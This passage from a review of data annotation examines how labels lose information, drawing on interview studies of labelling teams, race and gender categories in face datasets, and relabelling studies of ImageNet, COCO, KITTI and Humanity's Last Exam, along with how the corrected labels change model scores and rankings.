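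Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much annotators differ. The standard deviation between them in the separate-truths model was 1.19 on the log-odds scale. Even if the researchers knew each person's tendency exactly, and tendencies followed a bell curve, a sample of four would give a 95% interval for the standard deviation from about 0.7 to 4.4. Annotators would differ modestly at the lower end, while at the upper end some would reject almost none of their own labels and others nearly all of them. The 500 items don't narrow this interval, because they only make the estimates for these four people more precise.

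Four annotators are also too few to show whether groups of annotators share a reading. Two of the four may agree because they come from the same community, because they learned from the same training examples, or because both rely on the same shortcut, such as choosing entailment whenever the sentences share many words. A split could also separate experts from novices, in which case one side may be wrong. Chew and colleagues raise most of these possibilities, and describe their diagnostic as evidence towards human label variation rather than proof of it.

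A stronger test would need many more annotators, all labeling the same items twice, some time apart, and a record of who they were. Chew and colleagues estimate that the extra cost would be modest. Teams that already have several labels per item can do part of the analysis without a second round, separating differences between items from differences between annotators.

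## Field studies of how labels are made

Researchers have interviewed annotation teams, watched them work, and read the documentation of finished datasets to learn why teams choose one label over another and why their reasons so rarely reach the people who use the dataset. Information theory sets limits on what a label can hold, but it doesn't explain these choices or why the reasons for them get lost.

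Harvey and colleagues began with 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026. They found recommended practices and criticism of finished datasets, but struggled to find accounts of how teams actually make decisions. So they interviewed ten researchers for an hour each in November and December 2025. All ten had annotated data and nine had also managed annotation projects, mostly in law and education.

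### Decisions made before the labelling starts

Some information is lost before any annotator sees an item. One interviewee wanted crowdworkers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. He had collected the pages automatically, and they were full of formatting code that would make the text hard to read. Stripping out the code could also remove the bold type, font sizes and colours, which affect how clear the terms are. A warning in large red letters would then look the same as one in small grey print, and the labels would measure only the clarity of the wording.

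Six of the ten had trouble choosing the unit of annotation, the amount of material that gets one label. One was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, such as remarks that sexualise a woman. People in court interrupt each other constantly, so her team couldn't tell whether to code an exchange once or three times. They chose longer stretches of text to increase agreement between annotators, but the labels then no longer recorded repetition. If one lawyer says five times in an exchange that a woman wanted sex, and another says it once, both exchanges get a single code. The interviewee knew that a remark affects listeners more when they hear it five times than when they hear it once.

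Teams also had to decide whether to record how certain annotators were, whether to offer fixed answers or a text box, and whether annotators should work alone or reach a consensus. Guidelines that covered every case could become too long to read. All ten interviewees had to choose experts, crowdworkers, AI or some mixture. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said limits on money or time kept them from using experts regularly. Two said that AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that the AI's errors were harder to explain.

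Published papers rarely discuss such choices. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections labelled for negation, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones. One reason is that teams often treat a decision as a default, and they don't write down a choice they haven't noticed making.

### Five sources of annotation problems

Harvey and colleagues sort the problems that result into five sources. The examples here come from the invented newspaper dataset.

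| Source | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator looks only for swear words |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | The guidelines don't cover a comment that humiliates a reader who stays |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | "You again!" could be an attack or a greeting, and the thread is missing |
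| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values, feelings or beliefs | Two annotators read a comment the same way but differ over whether it is cruel |
| Identity | The annotator is not the kind of annotator the team wanted | The team wants human reactions, and a worker pastes the comments into a chatbot |

All five can produce the same three-to-two vote in the file. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers often treated every low-agreement label as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the cause is ambiguous guidelines or missing information, their replacements will disagree too.

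The source of a problem is not always obvious. A missing thread makes an item impossible to label, but it is missing because the newspaper's team left it off the page. The source of subjectivity is harder to identify, because subjectivity is a problem only if the team wanted a single answer. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions or a refined annotation scheme for both subjectivity and ambiguity. But if the newspaper told its annotators to ignore their own experience of abuse, agreement would probably rise, and the editor would no longer learn how a comment strikes the people it targets.

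### Why teams pursue agreement that they distrust

Seven of the ten interviewees calculated agreement between annotators. Four, including three of those seven, said high agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are correct, but they felt they often needed a high score for others to accept their data. One described a gap between what peer reviewers accept as good enough and what researchers ought to do.

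Agreement is also easy to measure, since it takes only a second set of labels. Four interviewees compared their labels with "gold" labels, a small set that a team treats as correct and that often comes from experts. But two warned that a team with an unrepresentative gold sample will keep missing the same problems.

The need for agreement or a single label can change the data as well as how it is reported. The trial-transcript team lengthened its unit of text partly to raise its agreement score. Three interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but the next step in their projects required one label per item.

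Eight of the ten also checked face validity informally, by reading through some of the labels, but did not document or publish the results. In earlier research that Harvey and colleagues cite, people often found label errors in public datasets they reused, and generally kept them to themselves. Later users are therefore more likely to see the agreement score than the doubts of someone who read the data.

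### What experts know and what they write down

Labelling teams that include domain experts still have to negotiate what their labels mean. Michael Muller and colleagues studied such teams in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) and found that some designed their labels in a principled way, some iteratively and some by improvisation. They observed that the names and meanings of labels are "malleable, changeable, and negotiable", depending on who applies them. If a team changes what a label means partway through, the same label can mean different things in different parts of the dataset.

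Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied what happens when other experts try to use such labels. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital in 2019, watching 23 physician managers assess five AI tools. They sat in on 31 meetings and held 22 interviews.

The managers first looked at each tool's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The published AUCs were high. A tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray had 0.989, and one for mammograms had 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists. The managers then tested the tools in pilots, where the hospital's own specialists supplied the correct answers. All five tools fell short of expectations, and one manager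 called the brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

Looking for an explanation, the managers examined how the labels had been made. For the mammogram tool, they learned that the labellers had not looked at patients' earlier images. The developers had arranged this on purpose, so that the humans and the AI would judge the same evidence. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore earlier images. (The paper also lists biopsy results as the ground truth behind the tool's published score, so it isn't clear how much these readings affected that score.)

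Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish know-what from know-how. Know-what is the conclusion an expert can state, such as "malignant". Know-how is the practice that makes the conclusion trustworthy, such as comparing images over time, weighing the patient's history or ordering another test. The labels recorded only the conclusions, and some of the labels came from people working without their usual methods.

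The managers then began to doubt their own labels. To judge a bone's age, a radiologist compares the X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas. Different radiologists use different atlases, and no later test shows who was right. One manager admitted that she had no idea how good the experts were. These doubts also weaken the pilots as evidence against the tools, because a poor score could mean that the tool was wrong, that the local radiologists were wrong, or that the two hospitals followed different standards. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that the published scores hadn't given the managers the information they needed.

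Three of the five tools went forward anyway. For brain tumours, the managers thought their existing way of measuring them was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The chest X-ray tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still make the diagnosis. For its pilot, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many cases would move up. Their view of the condition was the same, but they were now using the label to decide which cases were urgent.

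The people who build medical AI are often aware of these weaknesses. *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (Högberg, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, and takes its title from a remark by one of them. Another interviewee, who was using a medical register to train a model to find anomalies in ultrasound images, pointed out that someone might have noticed an anomaly but failed to record it. He had to assume that the register was right to have a ground truth at all.

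How often a label is missing can depend on the disease. A heart attack is hard to leave out of a patient's records, but unmedicated type 2 diabetes can easily go unrecorded. Labels also depend on which diagnosis codes doctors use, which one developer put at perhaps a hundred out of thousands. A model trained on these records therefore partly learns doctors' coding habits.

A developer working on breast cancer preferred data from elite hospitals because he had seen studies in which one hospital was, in extreme cases, four times as accurate as another. His team also valued the outcome five years after a scan more than the radiologist's verdict at the time, since a later diagnosis can reveal a cancer the radiologist missed. Both choices probably improve the labels, but they restrict the dataset to certain hospitals and to patients whose later history is available.

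### What a few interviews can establish

The interview about trial transcripts is enough to show that a team can raise agreement by discarding information it knows to be important, but ten interviews can't show how common this is. Seven of the ten researchers calculated agreement. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 35% to 93% of all researchers doing so. The sample was not random, because Harvey and colleagues picked people with varied experience and opinions and found others through referrals. All ten were researchers in North America.

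Small samples also miss rare problems. If a problem affects one project in twenty, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen projects will include no example of it.

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Högberg paired six of her interviews with short visits to the interviewees' labs. Lebovitz and colleagues attended meetings for months and interviewed some managers more than once, so they saw opinions change as the pilot results came in, though only in one department of one hospital.

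These studies also draw mostly on people who design or judge labels, and much less on people who label for a living. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) covers more of the hierarchy, with several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. It examines who gets to decide which categories best describe an item. Harvey and colleagues cite it as evidence that annotation work can reinforce imbalances of power.

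Teams in law, education and medicine report similar difficulties, so it is unlikely that the problems are limited to one field. Estimating how common they are requires counting the datasets that have them.

### Categories for people

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in a set of 277 research papers on facial analysis. Of the databases, 33 labelled individual images by gender, and 15 of those 33 also labelled them by race. Another 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women.

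Only 4 of the 33 databases with gender labels had documentation describing how annotators assigned them, and only 2 of those 4 also gave a source for their definition of gender. For race, the documentation described the process for 6 of 15 databases and gave a source for 3 of those 6. A team may have thought carefully about its categories without writing about it, but people using the database still can't tell from the documentation how the labels were assigned.

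Almost all the databases divided gender into male and female. One had the labels "male" and "attractive woman", with no label for other women or for attractive men. The racial categories varied much more. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian".

In MORPH, a face database built from public records, 33 people had a recorded race that differed from one photograph to another. For some, the MORPH team kept whichever race appeared at least half the time. For others, the team looked at the photographs and chose a race if there was wide consensus. They labeled the rest, including some people of mixed race, "Other". Cleaning the labels this way removed evidence that different officials, or the same official on different days, had seen the same person differently.

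Khan (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, used classifiers to learn the racial categories of several face datasets and compared the results. The datasets' racial systems differed substantially, even where the category names matched, and some categories were less consistent than others. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) argues that a race label taken from a photograph records how the annotator perceives the person, which would help explain these differences. Researchers who use such labels to check whether a system treats racial groups equally may get different answers from different datasets.

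Some teams have tried alternatives to the usual race and gender labels. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits, used a dermatologist's scale of skin types because its makers considered racial labels unstable. Skin type is more visible than race, but Harvey and colleagues cite a 2023 study showing that judgements of skin tone are subjective too. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset included a gender score between 0 and 1, but the ends of the scale were still male and female.

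Emotion labels raise a different difficulty, because a feeling can change within seconds. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Benedetta Catanzariti interviewed people who labelled videos of faces. The labels were meant to capture fine-grained emotional states at particular moments, but the practitioners judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could predict something much broader, such as whether a person was generally sad. A model could pass that test even if many of the labels were wrong.

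The largest revision in this group was to ImageNet. Its full version contained 2,832 categories of people, taken from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students mark the categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as those based on religion or sexual orientation. The students marked 1,593 categories, covering about 600,000 images. The team judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 described something visible in a photograph.

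ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each concept and asked crowdworkers to click on the ones that showed it. Concepts that were hard to picture needed more workers to agree, but many were included anyway. One was "philanthropist", although a picture can't show whether someone is a philanthropist. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, the task was impossible, and the workers agreed by relying on shared assumptions about what a philanthropist looks like.

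Yang and colleagues planned to remove the 1,593 marked categories and recommended training image-recognition models on only the 158 visual ones. Their method also simplified, since the students could only flag a category or leave it, not rate how offensive it was. The team also had crowdworkers label the gender, skin colour and age of people in the images, but decided it would be unethical to release those labels directly. The familiar 1,000-category version of ImageNet contains only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so most of the problem was in the larger collection.

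MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs. Its makers wrote that it covered "all the major races in the world", which they listed as "Caucasian, Mongoloid, and Negroid". The dataset was no longer available when Scheuerman and colleagues did their review, but the review doesn't link its disappearance to those categories.

### Is every ground truth a construction?

Human choices are easy to see in a label for race. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, who hold that every ground truth is a human construction, also find them in labels that seem much more straightforward.

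One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28, removing about 95% of the pixels, because computers had little memory. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only the small size, so people still shrink modern scans even though memory is no longer a constraint. In a medical case they cite, undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

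The first of four objections that Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff answer is that some datasets are the best available representation of natural facts. They reply that anyone who traces the steps behind such a dataset will find points where it could have turned out differently. This is true, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would have been equally good. A digit that its writer meant as a 7 is a 7 at any image resolution, and a poisonous mushroom is poisonous whatever a field guide says. The argument works best for the choice of categories, items and sources, but once those are fixed, a label can still be right or wrong.

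Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff cite evidence that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, which counts against another objection, that experts or crowds neutrally report what is there. The radiologists who doubted their own bone-age labels fit this evidence. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no correct answer, but it means somebody has to choose whose answer to record.

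The paper argues that more data, or more kinds of data, might help a model work in more settings but cannot remove the element of choice. Adding a million photographs to ImageNet's people categories, for example, would not make philanthropy visible. Records of donations might help, but someone would then have to decide how much a person must give to count as a philanthropist.

The last objection is that documenting all these choices is too much work. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff reply that the work is necessary for people to use datasets appropriately, and that the effort should be weighed against the consequences of overestimating a model. They don't estimate the size of either. Harvey and colleagues' interviews suggest that effort is only part of the obstacle, because researchers already do some of the checking but leave it out of their papers, while reviewers ask for an agreement score.

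## Studies that relabel existing benchmarks

Interviews and fieldwork show how labels lose information, but not how often. Relabelling studies can count some of these losses in individual benchmarks. Researchers relabel the same items more carefully, then score the same models against both the old and new labels. Because the items and the models' answers stay the same, any difference in score comes from the labels.

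That difference is

change in score = (g − l) / N

where N is the number of items, g is the number of answers that are right only by the new labels, and l is the number that are right only by the old ones. Suppose the newspaper relabels 1,000 comments and 100 labels change. If its classifier's answers match 55 of the new labels and 45 of the old ones, its score rises by one percentage point, although the verdict on 100 answers has changed. A benchmark can therefore have many wrong labels even if correcting them hardly moves the scores.

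### One label per photograph

The fullest example is ImageNet-1k. Its validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50,000 photographs with one label each. The labels date from 2012, and researchers still score models against them, usually by top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's first choice matches the label.

An ImageNet label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph. The crowdworkers who checked the search results only had to confirm that the class appeared, not identify what else was in the picture. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade and a T-shirt. These are all ImageNet classes too, so a model that answered "desk" would be marked wrong even though the photograph shows a desk.

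Researchers have relabelled ImageNet before. In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues asked people which of the classes proposed by a group of models were correct for each image. Their ReaL score counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the confirmed classes. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets and showed that label errors can change which model ranks higher. These two projects and two others found that between 11% and 22% of the ImageNet images had several valid labels. But all four kept ImageNet's original classes, some of which overlap, and their corrections are inconsistent with one another.

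In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) labeled the images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice immediately and gave it every label that applied. The table compares the new labels, called ReImageNet, with the old ones.

| What the new annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label correct, no other listed class | 28,685 | 57.4% |
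| Original label correct, other listed classes too | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Original label wrong, one other listed class | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Original label wrong, several other listed classes | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No listed class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the last three rows, which add up to about 12% of images. The two rows with several classes add up to 33.3%, and in most of those images the original label is correct but incomplete.

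Some errors are easy to see, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take research to identify. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### Definitions that changed during the work

Earlier research had already listed many of ImageNet's problems, so Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance and have trained annotators apply them. But many of the hard questions came up only during labelling, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a television counts if it is visible only in a barbershop mirror. The team addressed these by adding attributes to the labels, including one for toys and drawings, one for reflections and one for objects identifiable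 only by reading text in the image.

The rule about which objects to label also changed. At first, annotators had to label every object they could find. They zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only from the surroundings. The labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked, so the team restricted the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Which objects stand out is still a matter of judgement, and Volkov and colleagues list this among the remaining differences between annotators. They also attribute their high share of images with several labels (33.3%) partly to the original, exhaustive rule.

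Many class names also did not match the images filed under them. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its images, wrote a working definition and sometimes gave the class a new name. Some of the 12% may therefore be wrong only under the revised definitions, and those would not be label errors in the strict sense. A mistake in a shared definition also affects every image in the class.

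The annotators then began checking their earlier work against the final guidelines. They had not finished when the paper appeared, but the team expected only minor changes.

### Why some scores rose more than others

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one listed class, counting an answer as right if it matched any valid label. Five of them show the pattern:

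| Model | Kind | Old labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (large) | Matches images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 |

Multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words, gained 5 to 6 points. Supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, where models gained less the more they depended on ImageNet's training data.

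The likely reason is that supervised models learn the dataset's mistakes along with its classes. If a search for one kind of snake regularly returned another, the error would appear in both the training and test labels, and a model that learned it would be marked correct for repeating it.

The published figures support this explanation. EVA-02 matched a new label on about 1,400 of the 4,150 images that had a wrong original label and contained some other listed class. On images where the original label was valid, the new labels could only add to its score. Since its total rose by only about 24 images, it must have lost credit on at least 1,370 images, a third of the 4,150, where its answer had matched the wrong original label. A random guess among the 1,000 labels would match the wrong one 0.1% of the time. Confusing two similar animals would produce matches far more often, so some of the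 1,370 may not come from errors in the training labels.

GPT-5.4 gained about 2,450 images overall. In at least 620 of them, the original label was valid but incomplete and the model had named something else in the picture, so this part of the gain comes from a more permissive rule. To test models more strictly, the team cut out 38,628 regions that each contained exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 led Gemma 4, another multimodal language model, by 16 points on whole images and by 12 on these regions.

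With the new labels, EVA-02 stayed first and the multimodal language models stayed last, but the middle of the ranking changed. The large SigLIP 2 model rose from fourth to third, and the supervised EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth. The overall order under the old labels is therefore mostly sound, but using them to choose between two similar models is risky.

### Objects without labels

In object detection, a model has to find every object of certain kinds and draw a box around each one. An annotator who overlooks a pedestrian therefore creates an error without writing down anything false. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four widely used datasets. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds so that later ones could add what earlier ones had missed. Others drew boxes around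 the marked objects, and at least 11 people then voted on what each box contained. (Later sections discuss what such spreads of votes are good for.)

Relabelling raised the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI, a set of street scenes, by 40% in COCO, a set of everyday scenes, by 8.6% in Pascal VOC and by 5.1% in Cityscapes. Experts also checked samples of images and estimated that the old KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. For COCO, the estimates were 13.1% and 6.1%.

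KITTI's makers had marked some regions "don't care", and COCO's had sometimes labelled a group instead of its members. Penquitt and colleagues labelled the individual objects in these regions and groups, so some of their additions were not oversights in the original labels. Many of the other additions were small or hard to identify. When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with a vote share of at least 0.8, the missing objects in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961, and those in COCO from 16,219 to 2,685. So the original annotators had labelled most of the large, clear objects, and the increases of 40% and 60% mainly reflect how differently the two labelling schemes treat small or unclear ones.

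Relabelling COCO also did little to make its class labels more accurate. Experts judged 3.9% of the original labels and 4.4% of the new ones to be wrong, a difference well within the margin of error.

The effect on scores depended on the dataset. The scores are average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and reports few false ones.

| Detector | COCO, old → new labels | KITTI, old → new labels |
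|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 → 47.2 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 65.3 → 26.7 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stayed largely stable. This is fair for COCO, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six detectors to first. Grounding DINO takes object names as text and is not limited to one dataset's categories. Some of the objects it found in KITTI had no label, so the old scoring counted them as false alarms. The other three detectors in the table had been tuned to KITTI's own labels and had probably learned to leave such objects out.

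RT-DETR had learned the labeling scheme it was given, so its 51-point fall doesn't show that it is a bad detector. Which score is more useful depends on whether the user needs to detect the objects that KITTI's makers chose to ignore.

### Test sets built on ImageNet

Researchers have derived many test sets from ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by the original procedure, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a classifier got wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels in these sets are wrong by taking the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed and counting how often the label contradicted both. The rate of contradiction was 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in six derived sets than in ImageNet. They concluded that the derived sets inherit ImageNet's labelling errors and amplify them.

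The ratios don't quite support this. The team compared the models' answers with corrected labels for ImageNet but with uncorrected labels for the derived sets. The ImageNet rate therefore mostly reflects mistakes that the two models share, while the rate for the derived sets also includes label errors. The two rates would differ even if the derived sets were no worse than the original ImageNet.

The team also subtracted one rate from the other to get a minimum number of wrong labels, which is more informative. The minimum is 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 (4.4%), 2,861 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch (5.6%) and 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A (5.8%). These figures assume that the two models share mistakes equally often on the new images, which is doubtful for a deliberately difficult set like ImageNet-A.

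### How hard test sets collect wrong labels

When models score too well on a benchmark, researchers often keep only the items the models still get wrong. But a model can be marked wrong because the item is hard or because its label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often each happens by applying such filters to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and checking the remaining images against ReImageNet.

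| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those that four models all get wrong (the rule behind ImageNet-D) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Those that all 66 supervised classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

(The first figure is 11.1% and not 12% because Guo set aside images whose new annotation was marked unsure.)

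The pattern follows from a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that the filter keeps, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels among the kept images is then

θ = πc / f

For the strictest filter, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so c must be about 21%. The same filter keeps less than 2% of the correctly labelled images. Since a wrongly labelled image is about twelve times as likely to remain, the filter works much like a tool for finding label errors, except that the benchmark's builder keeps what it finds. (Purpose-built tools for that job, such as confident learning and item response methods, belong to the section on auditing.)

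Only 11% of the remaining images were hard in the intended sense, meaning that the label was correct, the image had a single labelled object and no classifier could name that object.

Guo also examined a published benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-Hard. It consists of images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still noisy. About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could look them up in ReImageNet. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear result, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

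Correcting those labels changed the scores surprisingly little. When Guo accepted only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found, the best of 103 models rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the change includes zero. The model's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of its answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, which added about 9 points, but 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong, which removed about 8. A more lenient rule, which added the new labels but kept the old ones, raised the same model from 62.5% to 70.5% because it allowed the gains without the losses. Under the strict rule, models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

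Selecting hard items doesn't have to fill a benchmark with errors. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, judged 10% of the labels in a sample from ImageNet-A to be wrong, with an interval of 5% to 16%. That is no worse than ImageNet as a whole, even though ImageNet-A had the highest of Volkov and colleagues' ratios. After models had filtered the images, people chose clear photographs of single objects, which may have helped. The classifier used in the filtering also had only 200 classes to choose from, and Guo found that restricting the choice in this way makes a filter stricter without making it collect more errors.

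Guo also looked for images that were both hard and correctly labelled, starting with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. According to both ReaL and ReImageNet, 444 of these showed only the labelled class. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so the verified images were still difficult, but less so than the full set.

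### One answer per question

In language benchmarks, the label is often an entry in an answer key. A single entry leaves out any other acceptable answers, the assumptions behind the chosen one, and how sure its author was. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test for AI, concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the draft is accepted when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware can produce slightly different numbers in each role. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. The key has room for only one answer, although an engineer could defend the first and a theorist the second.

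The best-known relabelling of a language benchmark is MMLU-Redux (2024), in which Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, they could account for most of the marks lost by a model that scored 92%. Leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which presents Humanity's Last Exam as a harder replacement.

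The exam's 2,500 questions went through a filter much like the ones Guo studied. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the makers discarded any exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. This favours questions with a wrong answer key, since models will rarely match it. The makers also did not expect reviewers to verify an answer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Scale AI adds that the makers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. That makes sense for a test of expertise, but it leaves the questions whose answers a reviewer would find hardest to look up.

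In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Zhai and colleagues later checked every subject. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions that seemed fixable. The exam ended up in three parts:

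| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 73% includes many questions for which only the explanation accompanying the answer was revised, which doesn't affect a model's score. The paper's scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the exam as a whole. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, the part used for scoring, needed a correction to their wording or answer.

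The seven models in the paper's main table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the whole exam. Their order did not change, except that two models tied at 30.0% separated slightly. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which compares how sure a model says it is with how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong.

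After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed questions but only 43.3% on the exam as a whole. One explanation is that many of these questions were never especially hard and had passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong. Another is that the people making the repairs could see models' earlier attempts and leaned towards answers that models tend to give, although experts had the final say and Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement between models as proof. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was not unusual.

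The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities and divided them equally between reasoning and knowledge. The firm warns that its scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. For the original, it used 2,158 questions without images, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's questions have images. A higher score on HLE-Diamond could therefore come from better labels, different questions or a better model.

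### What relabelling leaves in place

A relabelled benchmark keeps its old items and, for the most part, its old categories. ImageNet's photographs date from 2012 or earlier and may not show what some classes of object look like today. ReImageNet identifies 1,886 images that fit none of the 1,000 classes, so its labels can't describe what those images show. It also doesn't address ImageNet's problematic categories or where its images came from. ReImageNet's annotators all had European backgrounds and had to learn about objects such as the abaya from material online.

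Answers are also easier to correct in some subjects than in others. Zhai and colleagues limited their revisions to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. In engineering and the humanities, they left about three-quarters of the questionable answers as uncertain. Dropping the uncertain questions makes the exam more reliable, but it then covers less of what the original was meant to test.

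Careful relabelling doesn't produce a final answer. ReaL and ReImageNet cover the same photographs, but Guo found that they agree on whether the original label is right in only 86% of cases. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 11.1% according to ReImageNet. Part of the difference may arise because ReaL's raters could only accept or reject classes that models had proposed, so they could not record an object that every model had missed.

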